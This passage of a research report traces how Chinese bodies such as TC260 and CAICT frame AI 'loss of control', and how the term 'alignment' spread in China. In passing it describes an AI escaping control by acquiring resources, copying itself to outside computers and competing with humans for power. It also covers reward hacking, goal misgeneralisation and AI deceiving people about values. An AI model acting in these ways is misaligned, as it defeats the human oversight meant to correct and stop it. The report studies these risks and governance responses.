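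Nobody has identified the person who wrote the passage. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, TC260 led the drafting and gathered input from across the AI community to produce something industry would accept. Geopolitechs calls the result a governance "toolbox" rather than hard law. A foreign idea could have entered this process by many routes, and the drafters did not record which they used.

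### What changed in Framework 2.0

The second edition came out on 15 September 2025. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) reports that the Chinese government drafted the new edition with professional institutions, research organisations and leading companies. Sheehan and Singer see growing concern in it about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

In the second edition, TC260 kept all five steps in the passage on escape from control, from acquiring resources to competing with humans for control, but gave it a new heading, "自我意识"觉醒、脱离人类控制 ("awakening of 'self-awareness', escape from human control"). The first edition had tied the danger to the rapid development of AI in general. The second says that a sudden, unexpected leap in AI's intelligence cannot be ruled out (不排除). The Chinese word for the leap, 跃迁, is also the physics term for an electron's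 jump between energy levels. If AI could advance by such a jump, a steady record of safe systems would be weaker evidence of future safety than if AI improved smoothly.

The English version of this passage in the glossary by Tsinghua CISS makes self-awareness more important than it is in Chinese. In the Chinese, becoming self-aware and seeking power are simply items on a list. In the English, AI becomes self-aware and this "could drive AI to seek external power". Someone who read only the English could reasonably object that TC260 had confused consciousness with ambition, but the Chinese sentence does not commit the committee to that view. (It does put "self-awareness" first in the heading, though in quotation marks.)

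The larger change is a new principle, 可信应用、防范失控, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control". Under it, China is to promote basic rules for trustworthy AI that cover technical protection, value alignment and cooperative governance. Most of the principle's remaining wording comes from older documents. AI's evolution must be 安全、可靠、可控, "safe, reliable and controllable", three adjectives that the State Council applied to AI's development in 2017. AI must also remain 始终处于人类控制之下, "always under human control", a phrase from the Ethical Norms of 2021. Between these two phrases, TC260 inserted a demand to guard strictly against 威胁人类生存发展的失控风险, "loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development".

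That insertion puts both older phrases in the same sentence as a threat to human survival, so in this document at least they cannot refer only to industrial policy or consumer protection. The new phrase soon appeared elsewhere. AI Safety in China reports that in November 2025 an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, called for consensus on "uncontrollable risks that could threaten human survival and development".

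An appendix sets out the basic rules for trustworthy AI, including that developers regularly test whether a model might pose a risk of loss of control. The Tsinghua glossary gives the English as "Developers will be required to conduct regular testing", which sounds like a coming regulation. The Chinese it quotes, 开发者定期进行测试, means "developers conduct tests regularly" and does not contain 应 ("shall").

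Framework 2.0 also recommends circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically once something passes a set limit, as on a stock exchange, and "one-click control", which lets a person step in at once. These measures supply the means of shutdown that the Ethical Norms had left out. They suit an industrial robot or a trading program well, but they are weaker against the danger in the Framework's own risk entry, because switching off the original will not stop a system that has already copied itself onto outside computers. Circuit breakers would have to work before that point, and the people who set them would need to know which signs to look for.

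The Framework proposes to grade risk by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. A more capable system could therefore receive a higher grade even if its purpose stayed the same. This is a sensible way to deal with loss of control, since the danger comes largely from what a system can do. But it requires someone to measure intelligence, and a test that many systems pass today may be of little use if capability leaps suddenly.

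### Knowledge of weapons that gets out of hand

Framework 2.0 also uses 失控 for a second danger, 核生化导武器知识、能力失控, the loss of control over "knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". According to the committee, companies train their models on very broad collections of text, which include basic theory relevant to such weapons. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents while it answers, can add to what the model learned. The committee says that without effective management, extremists and terrorists could learn to design, make and use these weapons, and existing arms control systems would fail.

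Here governments and arms inspectors lose control of knowledge, while the AI may follow every instruction, so the remedies differ from those for losing control of the AI itself. A company can remove dangerous material from the training data or make the model refuse certain questions, but neither step would stop a system that was seeking power. Even a perfect off-switch would not help once a terrorist had copied down instructions for making a weapon.

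TC260's entry is closer to Liu Yidong's 2002 use of 失控, which described the growth of knowledge getting out of control, than to anything in Bostrom. Nothing suggests that the drafters had read Liu, and the worry about terrorists was by then also common among foreign AI companies. Still, the entry shows that a Chinese writer can naturally use 失控 when discussing dangerous knowledge, without having a rebellious machine in mind.

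The two meanings can be mixed in practice. Under a heading about international consensus on loss of control, the Framework first calls for tighter rules on the end use of AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile settings, then discusses trustworthy AI and tests for loss of control. A foreign diplomat who agreed to cooperate with China on "loss of control" would need to ask which of these the cooperation covered.

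### How state institutes ranked the danger

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), another think tank under the industry ministry, has tried to decide how much attention loss of control deserves. In the preface to its *AI Risk Governance Report* (2024), it wrote that it had drawn widely on international action and the efforts of various economies, and that ideas about AI risk were converging worldwide.

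In its November 2025 report, CAICT prioritizes risks by their potential harm, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Data leaks from chatbots are a medium priority because they are likely but not very harmful. AGI becoming self-aware and escaping control is a medium-to-low priority, because CAICT thinks this would do enormous harm but is improbable in the near term, and considers the technology immature. CAICT still asks for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

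The method makes sense for an agency with a limited budget and risks that grow gradually. It is less suited to the danger Framework 2.0 describes. If AI could make a sudden and unexpected leap, CAICT would observe a low near-term likelihood until shortly before it happened. Much therefore depends on the monitoring and preparation that CAICT adds to its ranking as a caution.

The report divides the frontier risks of AI models into "alignment resistance" and self-awareness. For self-awareness, CAICT cites a case in which AI agents conversed in a non-human language. This is weak evidence, because computers routinely exchange data in codes that people can't read. CAICT makes a stronger point about testing, observing that foreign evaluations focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

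CAICT's *AI Safety Governance Blue Book* (2026), published two months later, calls for a "dynamic" view of AI 安全. It gives practical reasons: defences are still experimental, AI risks are harder to test for than ordinary cybersecurity risks, and traditional management does not suit them.

### From a catalogue to draft standards

A list of risks gives engineers little practical guidance, so TC260 began planning possible standards to follow it. From 26 January to 21 February 2025, it invited comments on a draft AI Security Standards System. SESEC (2025) reports that the draft matched standards to the risks in Framework 1.0, which included three types intrinsic to the technology and four that arose in its application. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) highlighted the inclusion of frontier risks in standards plans from that period. On 22 September 2025, a week after Framework 2.0,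 TC260 issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services.

The clearest attempt to turn the Framework's ideas into instructions is TC260's draft *AI Application Security Guidelines: General Principles* (2026), which the secretariat put out for comment in January. One of its six principles is that ultimate control over AI must belong to humans, and that AI applications must not escape human control (脱离人类控制, the same words as in the Framework's heading). The draft lays out a procedure for anyone planning to use AI:

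1. Identify the risks with the help of Framework 2.0, and consider ethical effects with the help of the 2021 guide.
2. Give the application one of five grades, from "low" to "especially major", according to its setting, its level of intelligence and other factors.
3. Assess the "capability maturity" of each organisation that will build or run it, meaning how well that organisation can manage AI 安全.
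4. Improve or replace any organisation whose maturity falls below the grade of the application.

The planner should also provide for one-click takeover, a return to an earlier version and emergency shutdown. If the system's setting, intelligence or scale later changes markedly, the operator has to test it again and go back to planning if the safeguards no longer work. When the system is retired, the operator must dispose of the model's files so that nobody can restore or load them.

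The draft uses 失控 itself more modestly, in a provision on machines that interact with people in a physical space. It calls for a shutdown that is easy to operate by hand, 防止失控时无法停止, "to avoid being unable to stop it when it is out of control". The concern here is a physical machine like Wang's robot in a German factory, not a system that competes with humans for power. The sentence before this provision, on emergency shutdown in major incidents, contains both 应 ("shall") and 宜 ("should") in succession. Either this is a slip, or the drafters had not yet decided whether to require the ability or recommend it.

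Three people who drafted the 2026 text, Peng Juntao, Luo Hongwei and Wu Zijian, share their romanised names with authors listed in the 2019 white paper. One match could be chance, but three make it likely that some of the same specialists worked on both. The standards institute, Huawei and Alibaba's cloud company also took part both times. The committee's ideas about control therefore changed a good deal without a wholesale change of staff, which is weak evidence against the view that newcomers with foreign training simply brought in the new ideas.

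TC260 set up a working group for AI safety standards, known as WG9, which first met on 31 March 2026. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026), Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, used the meeting to call for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The priorities that TC260 published four days later were more immediate:

- grading applications by risk;
- assessing organisations' capability maturity;
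- services in which AI behaves like a person;
- agents (AI systems that act on a user's behalf);
- guardrails, which block unwanted inputs and outputs;
- data security and personal information.

Loss of control is not on that list by name, though the items on grading, agents and guardrails all bear on it.

Work on agents comes closest to addressing loss of control. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a report that proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. The report deals mainly with leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems. It also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI takes as a sign of some concern about loss of control. That seems right, although both measures would also help prevent more ordinary harms, such as financial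 losses to a bank's customers.

In April 2026 TC260 also returned to the subject of its 2021 guide with a draft on the ethical effects of AI applications. The draft stresses the proper handling of relations between AI and humans, society and nature, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026). Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that by mid-May more than 350 people from over 200 organisations had come to Shanghai to discuss WG9's 16 proposed national standards. In September 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a new version of the catalogue, Framework 3.0. An issue two weeks earlier had covered how China's AI regulator flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology.

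### Does Chinese have a definition?

By January 2026, then, TC260 had dealt with control in at least seven ways.

| Text | Wording | What is out of control, or might be |
|---|---|---|
| White paper, October 2019 | "Controllability" | People who abuse AI |
| Ethics guide, January 2021 | 失控性风险 | A system that exceeds its makers' plans and understanding |
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | AI tries to take control from humans | A system that has become a rival |
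| Framework 2.0, September 2025: risk entry | 脱离人类控制 | The same, after a sudden leap |
| Framework 2.0: principle | 威胁人类生存发展的失控风险 | Not specified |
| Framework 2.0: weapons entry | 知识、能力失控 | Knowledge of weapons and the ability to make them |
| Draft application guide, January 2026 | 防止失控时无法停止 | A machine near people that nobody can stop |

Li Qiang, who heads a military law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, tried to clarify the term in his entry on loss of control for the Tsinghua glossary. The entry is dated 28 December 2025, and the Tsinghua CISS web page is dated 20 January 2026. He begins with the ordinary sense of "control", which is to master something and keep it within bounds, and treats loss of control as its opposite. Under his definition, control is lost when the system does not operate in line with the goals humans intend, or when humans cannot effectively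 supervise it and intervene.

The "or" makes the definition very broad. Under the first part, a translation program that garbles a contract is out of control even though its owner can switch it off. Wang had classed such cases separately as "failure" (失效). Under the second part, a system that behaves perfectly can be out of control if nobody could stop it when it went wrong. If the definition used "and" instead, it would cover little except systems that misbehave and cannot be stopped, which is what most people who fear advanced AI have in mind.

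Li also includes the Framework's entry on weapons knowledge under his definition, where it fits badly. A chatbot that answers a terrorist's question does what its user intends, and its owner can still shut it down. The entry fits only if "human-intended" means what society wants rather than what the user wants, and Li does not say so.

Li's most original suggestion is to apply to AI systems two tests that international law uses to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if, besides paying, training or equipping the group, it helps to organise or plan the group's operations. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular act. A company that trained an AI agent and planned its work would therefore have overall control of it, but not effective control over a purchase the agent made without being told to. Courts use these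 tests to decide who is responsible for an act, so they are less useful to an engineer who wants to know whether anyone can stop an agent's next act.

Li's entry opens with the claim that appears to conflict with the 2021 guide, and its wording differs between the glossary's English and Chinese versions. In the English, Chinese literature has "no established definition" of loss of control in the context of AI. In the Chinese, such a definition "does not yet exist" (尚不存在), which is a stronger claim. Taken literally, the Chinese is wrong, because Wang defined an AI system that is out of control in 2020 and the TC260 guide defined loss-of-control risk in 2021. Li himself quotes a 2025 white paper on agents, which defines "behavioural loss of control" as an agent departing from its set course, with unpredictable physical consequences, because of a mismatched objective, a failure of resource management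 or a drift in its evolution.

The English version is defensible. None of these definitions had become standard, and TC260 did not reuse its own 2021 definition in the Frameworks, which presented the machine as a rival rather than a puzzling product. The guide also defined a class of ethical risk for companies to manage, while Li wanted a term that lawyers and diplomats from different countries could use for a condition of the machine. He may not have known about the guide, or may have thought it irrelevant.

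TC260's draft of January 2026 still refers planners to the 2021 guide for ethical effects. The draft defines 14 terms, from "artificial intelligence" to "data poisoning", but does not define 失控 ("loss of control").

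## How did "alignment" enter Chinese research and documents, and did returning researchers bring it?

In September 2025, TC260 called for "value alignment" in Framework 2.0 without saying whose values it meant. By then, Chinese engineers, lawyers, psychologists and philosophers were all using the word 对齐 (*duiqi*, "alignment"), with several different meanings. It had been common in Chinese writing on AI for only about two years.

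### From "belonging" to "lining up"

The English term isn't much older. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces it to the phrase "the value alignment problem" in an essay that Stuart Russell wrote in November 2014. A few American writers on AI risk adopted the phrase over the next two years. The shorter "AI alignment" became popular in 2018, when a newsletter and a new online forum used it in their names. If 对齐 appears in a Chinese text from before November 2014, it almost certainly means something else. Researchers in machine translation, for example, had long used it for matching the words of a sentence with those of its translation.

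The first Chinese translators of this debate did not use 对齐 ("align"). In the Chinese version of the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar principles, one heading is 价值归属 ("value belonging"), and the question of what value system AI should "be aligned with" becomes what value system it should "belong to" (归属于). Where the English describes goals and behaviour that "align with human values", the Chinese uses 相一致 ("consistent with"). Translating one verb two ways in a short document suggests that Chinese had no settled term yet. The institute also offered a Chinese version of Conn (2017), *How Do We Align Artificial Intelligence with Human Values?*, so Chinese readers could read about the question early, whatever word the translator used. In 2021 Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and their colleagues still wrote of "endowing" AI with human values.

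By September 2023, the Asilomar heading had become 价值观对齐 in *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* (Yi and Xie, 2023), which listed the same principles in a Chinese computing journal. Yi and Xie both worked at Microsoft Research Asia, the American company's Beijing laboratory. They defined 对齐 as controlling AI to fit human intentions, goals, preferences and ethical principles. Beijing's city government had used the word that May, and the Chinese translation of Christian's *The Alignment Problem* appeared the same year with 对齐 in its title.

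In July 2024 a group at Peking University published a Chinese overview of the field, *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024). It defines 对齐 as making AI's behaviour 相一致 with human intentions and values, using the same phrase that the Asilomar translator had improvised for "align".

Chinese authors write both 价值对齐 and 价值观对齐. 价值 is "value" in a broad sense, which includes the number a learning system assigns to an outcome. 价值观 means the values a person or society holds, and it also appears in 社会主义核心价值观, the official phrase for "core socialist values". Authors use the two forms too loosely for a reader to infer from the choice which values they mean.

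### Why chatbots made it an engineering task

A company that builds a language model first trains it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. The result can continue a text fluently, but it may answer a question with more questions, or repeat the abuse it found on the internet. To turn it into a chatbot, the company usually does four more things:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model trains on them.
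2. People compare pairs of the model's own answers and pick the better one.
3. A second model learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score.
4. The chatbot trains to produce answers with high scores.

Steps 2 to 4 are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard version, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores: P = 1 / (1 + e^−(A − B)). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%.

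Yi and Xie credit RLHF and similar alignment techniques with producing the conversational models of the ChatGPT period. A Chinese company that wanted a chatbot people would use had to do alignment work whether or not anyone there worried about superintelligence. That is probably why the term 对齐 spread much faster after 2022 than before, when Chinese readers knew it, if at all, from books about the distant future.

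Yi and Xie also give a formula for how well a model is aligned. In simplified form:

alignment of model M = average, over requests x and answers y, of P(v₁|y) + P(v₂|y) + …

Each v is a value on a chosen list, such as harmlessness or fairness, and P(v|y) is the probability that an answer satisfies it. If a model's answers satisfy harmlessness with probability 0.9 and fairness with probability 0.8, it scores 1.7 out of a possible 2. Because answers written by people wouldn't reach the maximum either, Yi and Xie would accept a model as aligned once its answers differ from human ones by less than some small amount. The formula works with any list of values, so an engineer can replace "fairness" with "loyalty to the Party" without changing anything else.

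Yi and Xie then gave ten models a psychological questionnaire on moral attitudes, asking each question three times. Recent aligned models leaned heavily towards care and fairness. On loyalty, authority and sanctity, they scored even lower than LLaMA, a Meta model that had not been aligned. Yi and Xie suggest that developers play down these three values because they vary more between cultures, and they warn that so short a test may not be reliable. If the pattern holds, aligning a model in the usual way already favours some people's morals over others'. A government that prizes respect for authority would have some reason to want models aligned to different values.

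### Robots that learn a commander's priorities

The best-known Chinese-linked work on alignment before ChatGPT was about robots rather than chatbots. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, July 2022) described a computer game in which a human commander sends three robot scouts across a dangerous map. The project came from the group of Song-Chun Zhu, a computer-vision researcher who had moved from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to Beijing two years earlier.

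The scouts have to find a safe path from one corner of a 20 by 20 tile map to the opposite one. On the way they can save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore more tiles or collect resources. Only the commander knows how much each goal matters, as percentages that add up to 100. Each round, every scout proposes a move, and the commander accepts or rejects it. The scouts have to work out the percentages from these answers.

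The scouts do this using two assumptions. The first is that a proposal the commander accepts probably fits the commander's priorities better than one the commander rejects. The second is that the commander is trying to teach them. Three proposals allow eight combinations of yes and no, so the scouts consider why a helpful teacher would have picked this combination over the other seven. The second assumption lets them learn more from each answer, which matters in a game with few rounds.

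The researchers divided 135 participants equally into three groups. One saw bare proposals, another also got a one-sentence reason for each, and the third got a full account of benefits and drawbacks. The researchers compared the scouts' estimate of how the commander ranked the goals with the commander's actual ranking, using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The coefficient reached 0.2 with bare proposals, 0.4 with brief reasons and 0.5 with full accounts. Ignoring ties, the scouts put 60%, 70% and 75% of pairs of goals in the right order. Guessing would get 50%, so the scouts learned rather little from the bare proposals.

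The researchers also asked commanders what they thought the scouts were aiming for. Commanders who saw no explanations didn't get better at this during the game. *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023), from BIGAI, the Beijing institute that Zhu founded, says that robots aligned with the user a quarter of the way through and that users understood the robots about halfway through. The halfway figure is for users who saw full explanations, while those who saw brief ones took until three-quarters of the way through. The explanations made no measurable difference to how much people trusted the scouts, perhaps because the scouts always reached the far corner in the end.

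In this work, "value" means the weight of a goal in a task, and the researchers chose the weights, not the participants. "Bidirectional" means that information flows both ways. The scouts learn what the commander wants and the commander learns what the scouts believe, but the commander's priorities stay fixed. The scouts also have no aims of their own to hide. The experiment is good evidence that explanations help a willing machine learn what someone wants, but it has little bearing on the unwilling machine Bostrom describes.

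### The Peking University survey

A much broader work followed in October 2023, when Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) surveyed the whole field in English in *AI Alignment*. Yang Yaodong of Peking University was the corresponding author, and the text was revised the following February. They define alignment as making AI systems "behave in line with human intentions and values". They argue that large-scale danger could arise if people build superintelligent systems, those systems pursue large-scale goals that conflict with human ones, and humanity loses control of its future as a result. The paper, led from Beijing, thus connects superintelligence, misalignment and loss of control in one argument and uses the usual terms for them.

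The survey sets four objectives, which its authors abbreviate to RICE:

- Robustness: the system keeps working properly in unfamiliar conditions and under attack.
- Interpretability: people can understand how it reaches its decisions.
- Controllability: people can direct it and intervene.
- Ethicality: it respects human moral norms.

The first three resemble the reliability, explainability and controllability that the science ministry's committee had asked for in 2019. The authors may have had that list in mind, though each item was also common in foreign work. By contrast, the "helpful, honest and harmless" standard of American chatbot companies does not mention being able to stop the system.

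The survey then divides alignment work into two parts. Forward alignment means training a system to be aligned, through human feedback and practice in varied conditions. Backward alignment means gathering evidence about whether the training worked and governing the system accordingly. It includes safety tests, attempts to understand how a model works internally, and rules from governments, companies and outside bodies.

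The survey illustrates why training alone isn't enough with CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin at the end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned to reach the end because doing so had always earned the reward in training. The survey calls this goal misgeneralization and separates it from reward hacking, in which a system exploits a badly chosen score, as the boat in Wang Yanyu's paper did. A better score would have helped with the boat, but the CoinRun agent needed more varied training, or a test with the coin moved before anyone relied on it.

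Gao Wen, whose 2021 paper on AGI did not use the word "alignment", is the last of the survey's 24 authors. How much of the text he wrote is unknown, but people around him had clearly begun using the term.

### Supervising systems cleverer than people

Research grew quickly from there. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted an average of nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in the six months to May 2024, up from six a month in the seven months before. Alignment was the most popular subject. (The count takes in only work on large models, so it would leave out Zhu's scouts.)

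By 2025 some of this research directly addressed how to align AI models more capable than their supervisors, a problem OpenAI had named "superalignment". In January, researchers at Alibaba tested whether a weak model could supervise a strong one better when given a debate between two strong models. Concordia AI reports that the debate helped. In March, researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu proposed that when an AI's answer is too hard for people to judge, they judge a critique of it instead, or a critique of that critique. People often found this easier and made fewer mistakes. But the AI models of the time struggled to criticise their own work in the same way, which is a serious problem if machines are to do most of the criticising.

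In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (2025), Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, acknowledges that many scholars think value alignment is the best way to manage present AI and AGI. But he thinks superalignment is paradoxical, because it requires the weak to defeat the strong. He would rather have a superintelligence treat "humans as ends". If people told it to shut down, it would do so without arguing or copying itself elsewhere. It is hard to see how this escapes the paradox, since someone would still have to build that principle into the machine and check that it was there.

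Sun and Wang, in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, call value alignment the dominant practical approach to AI ethics governance, but fear a "reverse value alignment" in which AI deceives people about values, people hand over authority, and AI's values finally colonise theirs. In *Value alignment is a pseudo concept*, Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at Tencent's research institute, argues that humanity is not a single subject with one set of values, and that alignment can't go in only one direction. His point about humanity is a strong objection to anyone who speaks of "human values" without saying whose they are. It applies less to Zhu's scouts, because they had only one commander.

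### Whose wishes, whose values?

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), a Google DeepMind paper, splits the alignment problem into two questions, how to put values into a machine and which values to put there. Three answers to the second question appear in Chinese texts: what the user intends, what people in general value, and what the state prescribes.

The state's list comes from the Interim Measures on generative AI, which the CAC and other agencies issued in July 2023. They require providers to uphold the twelve official core socialist values, which include prosperity, harmony and patriotism, and they forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. The rules don't use the word 对齐 (alignment), but a company can satisfy them with the same training that makes its chatbot polite.

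Suppose a user asks for a speech in favour of multi-party elections in China. A chatbot aligned with the user's intent would write it, and one aligned with widely shared human values probably would too, since most moral outlooks allow political argument. A chatbot that follows the 2023 rules would refuse. If the user asks for help poisoning a neighbour, human values and the official ones both call for a refusal, and only a chatbot that simply obeys the user would help. Testing a model only on requests like the poisoning one therefore can't show which of these two sets of values it has learned.

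Liu Chao's group of psychologists at Beijing Normal University (2025) defines the value alignment of AI by reference to goals set by "a certain person or a certain group" (某个人或某个群体). This definition allows for all three, since a customer is a person, and humanity and a political party are both groups.

### The word in policy, standards and draft laws

The city of Beijing put alignment into policy within weeks of an April 2023 Politburo meeting that promoted AGI. Heide writes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that the city's measures on AGI show interest in more work on 人类意图对齐, "alignment with human intent", and connects this interest with safety research at the leading AI companies. It could equally reflect a wish for better products, since the measures deal mostly with computing power, data and uses of AGI.

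The official English summary from the Beijing Municipal Government (2023) lists 21 measures and doesn't mention alignment, although the Chinese text uses the term 对齐. An English keyword search would therefore miss alignment in the city measures, while returning a false match in the foreign ministry's 2023 initiative. The summary's item on algorithms covers "efficient parallel training technologies and cognitive reasoning methodologies". If the phrase about intent comes from that part of the Chinese text, the city regarded alignment as one more way to tune a model.

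Ng counted six provincial-level governments with policies on AGI or large models by 2024, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. All six mainly promote development. *The State of AI Safety in China* lists alignment among the safety measures in such policies, along with ethics, testing and early warning of risks. Provinces often try out policies that the central government later adopts nationally, though many local experiments are never adopted.

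Industry bodies took up the word at about the same time. The AI Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee, set up a committee on safety governance in September 2023, and by the next spring the committee was exploring a project on alignment. It also published a benchmark that focuses on content and data, with a few questions on whether a model appeals for rights or shows "anti-humanity tendencies". In December 2024, 17 companies endorsed the Alliance's safety commitments, promising safety teams, testing and research on advanced AI, but Concordia AI's summary of the pledges doesn't mention alignment by name.

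In November 2023 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, supported RLHF as a way to pursue value alignment, in a paper mostly about information security and fake information. The National Natural Science Foundation then invited applications for its first projects on value alignment. One programme, worth 3 million yuan (about $400,000) in total, devoted two of its six research directions to the alignment and evaluation of large models. The sum is small for work on large models, but the programme gave university researchers an official heading to apply under.

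FLAMES, a test from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, combines different meanings of "alignment". It checks for ordinary harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony. Harmony is an old Confucian ideal and one of the twelve core socialist values, so a high score on that item could satisfy both traditionalists and official censors.

Legal scholars went furthest, proposing to make alignment a duty. After the government announced plans for a national AI law in June 2023, two groups wrote unofficial drafts. The first came from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and Concordia AI's translation of it appears as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The second, by a group of law professors, is Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, which AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic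 of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) dates to 16 March 2024. *The State of AI Safety in China* reports that these drafts include a provision on the value alignment of AGI. The provision was easy to overlook, as CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* introduces the professors' text as covering copyright and liability for misuse.

Such a duty would be hard to enforce. A court would have to decide whether a system counts as AGI and whether its values were aligned, and there is no agreed test for alignment. No court has had to do this, because no legislature has passed either draft. Officials from the CAC, two ministries and the legislature's legal affairs commission attended a discussion of the professors' draft, so the idea reached people who write laws. But Ng reports that a senior legislative official preferred to apply existing rules flexibly, and in 2025 the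 legislature's standing committee promised only more research on AI legislation.

Value alignment has been part of TC260's work since at least the first Framework. A researcher at a government cybersecurity centre highlighted it in a commentary on that text, alongside preventing loss of human control, and in January 2025 the committee listed "safety alignment" among subjects for future standards. Framework 2.0 includes value alignment in a principle about threats to human survival, where "value" most naturally means human values. However, the same committee's standard for chatbots lists violations of core socialist values first among its risks. A company that has to satisfy both documents will probably train one model to do so.

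| Text | Wording | Aligned with what |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, July 2022 | "Value alignment" | One user's priorities in one task |
| Beijing city measures, May 2023 | 人类意图对齐 | Human intent |
| Interim Measures, July 2023 | No 对齐 | Core socialist values |
| Yi and Xie, September 2023 | 道德价值观对齐 | Intentions, and morals that most people could accept |
| Ji and colleagues, October 2023 | "Alignment" | Human intentions and values |
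| Scholars' draft laws, 2023–2024 | Value alignment of AGI | Human values, most likely |
| Liu Chao's group, 2025 | AI价值观对齐 | Goals that any person or group sets |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | "Value alignment" | Human values, most likely |

### Did researchers carry the idea home?

Several of the best-known Chinese advocates of AI safety spent years abroad, so returning researchers are an obvious possible source of the term "alignment", though the dates rule some of them out.

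| Researcher | Abroad | In China | Could they have brought "alignment" with them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Doctorate at George Washington University, then American industry | Microsoft's Beijing laboratory from 1999, Baidu 2014–2019, Tsinghua from 2020 | No, the term came 15 years later |
| Andrew Yao | Doctorates at Harvard and Illinois, professor at Princeton | Tsinghua from 2004 | No, the term came ten years later |
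| Zhou Bowen | Doctorate at the University of Colorado, then IBM | JD.com from 2017, Tsinghua from 2022, head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory from 2024 | Just possible |
| Song-Chun Zhu | Doctorate at Harvard, then Brown, Stanford and UCLA | BIGAI and Peking University from September 2020 | Yes |
| Yang Yaodong | Doctorate at University College London, then King's College London | Peking University from 2022 | Possible by date |
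| Zeng Yi | No long post | Doctorate at Beijing University of Technology, then the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Built his career in China |

Yao and Zhang became prominent on AI safety in 2023 and 2024, partly through joint statements with foreign scientists, about two decades after they had settled in Beijing. Their years abroad gave them the English, standing and friends needed for meetings with foreign scientists. But they can't have brought the idea of alignment back with them, because it didn't yet exist when they returned.

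Zhou left IBM in 2017, when only a small circle used the term "alignment" and his own field was language technology. The Shanghai laboratory released FLAMES in late 2023, before he took charge, so its work on values didn't begin with him. The case for Yang is stronger, because by the time he came back any specialist in his field could have heard the term. But he had made his name in systems of many interacting agents, and the alignment work he is known for dates from 2023. The simplest explanation is that he turned to it in Beijing after ChatGPT, when other researchers did.

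That leaves Zhu, who fits the claim well. A booklet about BIGAI from the World Robot Conference (2026) dates his return to September 2020, and his group's paper on the scouts came out less than two years later. Eight of its nine authors listed a UCLA address, and three of those eight also listed BIGAI. This was an American project whose leader moved to Beijing while it was under way. In *XAI*, Yixin Zhu, a co-author, lists coverage by Xinhua, the state broadcaster CGTN and the official *Science and Technology Daily*. If those reports translated the title literally, 价值对齐 was in the state press four months before ChatGPT was released.

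It is much less clear that the later documents got the word from him. Beijing's 2023 measures concern large language models and refer to aligning with intent, as chatbot developers did, whereas Zhu's group wrote about value alignment between people and robots. Yi and Xie, in the same city, based their account on RLHF and on experiments with openly released models. Both papers do start from Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is one they "really desire", but Wiener's work was widely available, so this doesn't show that Yi and Xie took the idea from Zhu.

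The Peking University survey supports the same conclusion. Its authors include Zhu and Yang, but also researchers then at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Southern California, and two members of Concordia AI, none of whom had to move to China to collaborate. The survey draws on foreign papers throughout, and even its diagram of the dangers of a power-seeking AI is adapted from Wikipedia. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Li, Shi and colleagues at Wuhan University of Technology, addresses nearly the same problem as Zhu's work with scouts. It starts from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method from Russell's group at Berkeley that the Wuhan researchers could learn by reading about it.

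Other routes also did not involve returning researchers. Of the 11 main Chinese safety research groups that Concordia AI identified in 2024, one belonged to Microsoft and another, ByteDance's, did its safety work in the United States. Zhang Ya-Qin had run the Microsoft laboratory, but long before it studied alignment. Zeng Yi, who built his career in Beijing, led the drafting of the May 2019 principles under which AI should "conform to human values". Zhu did not return until more than a year later.

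Returnees' support for alignment is also weak evidence that they brought the idea to China, because so many of the country's senior computer scientists have studied or worked abroad that almost any idea popular among them will have returnees among its advocates. Stronger evidence would be returnees' groups publishing on alignment well before comparable groups without returnees. Zhu's group published that early, but Yang's and Zhou's did not.

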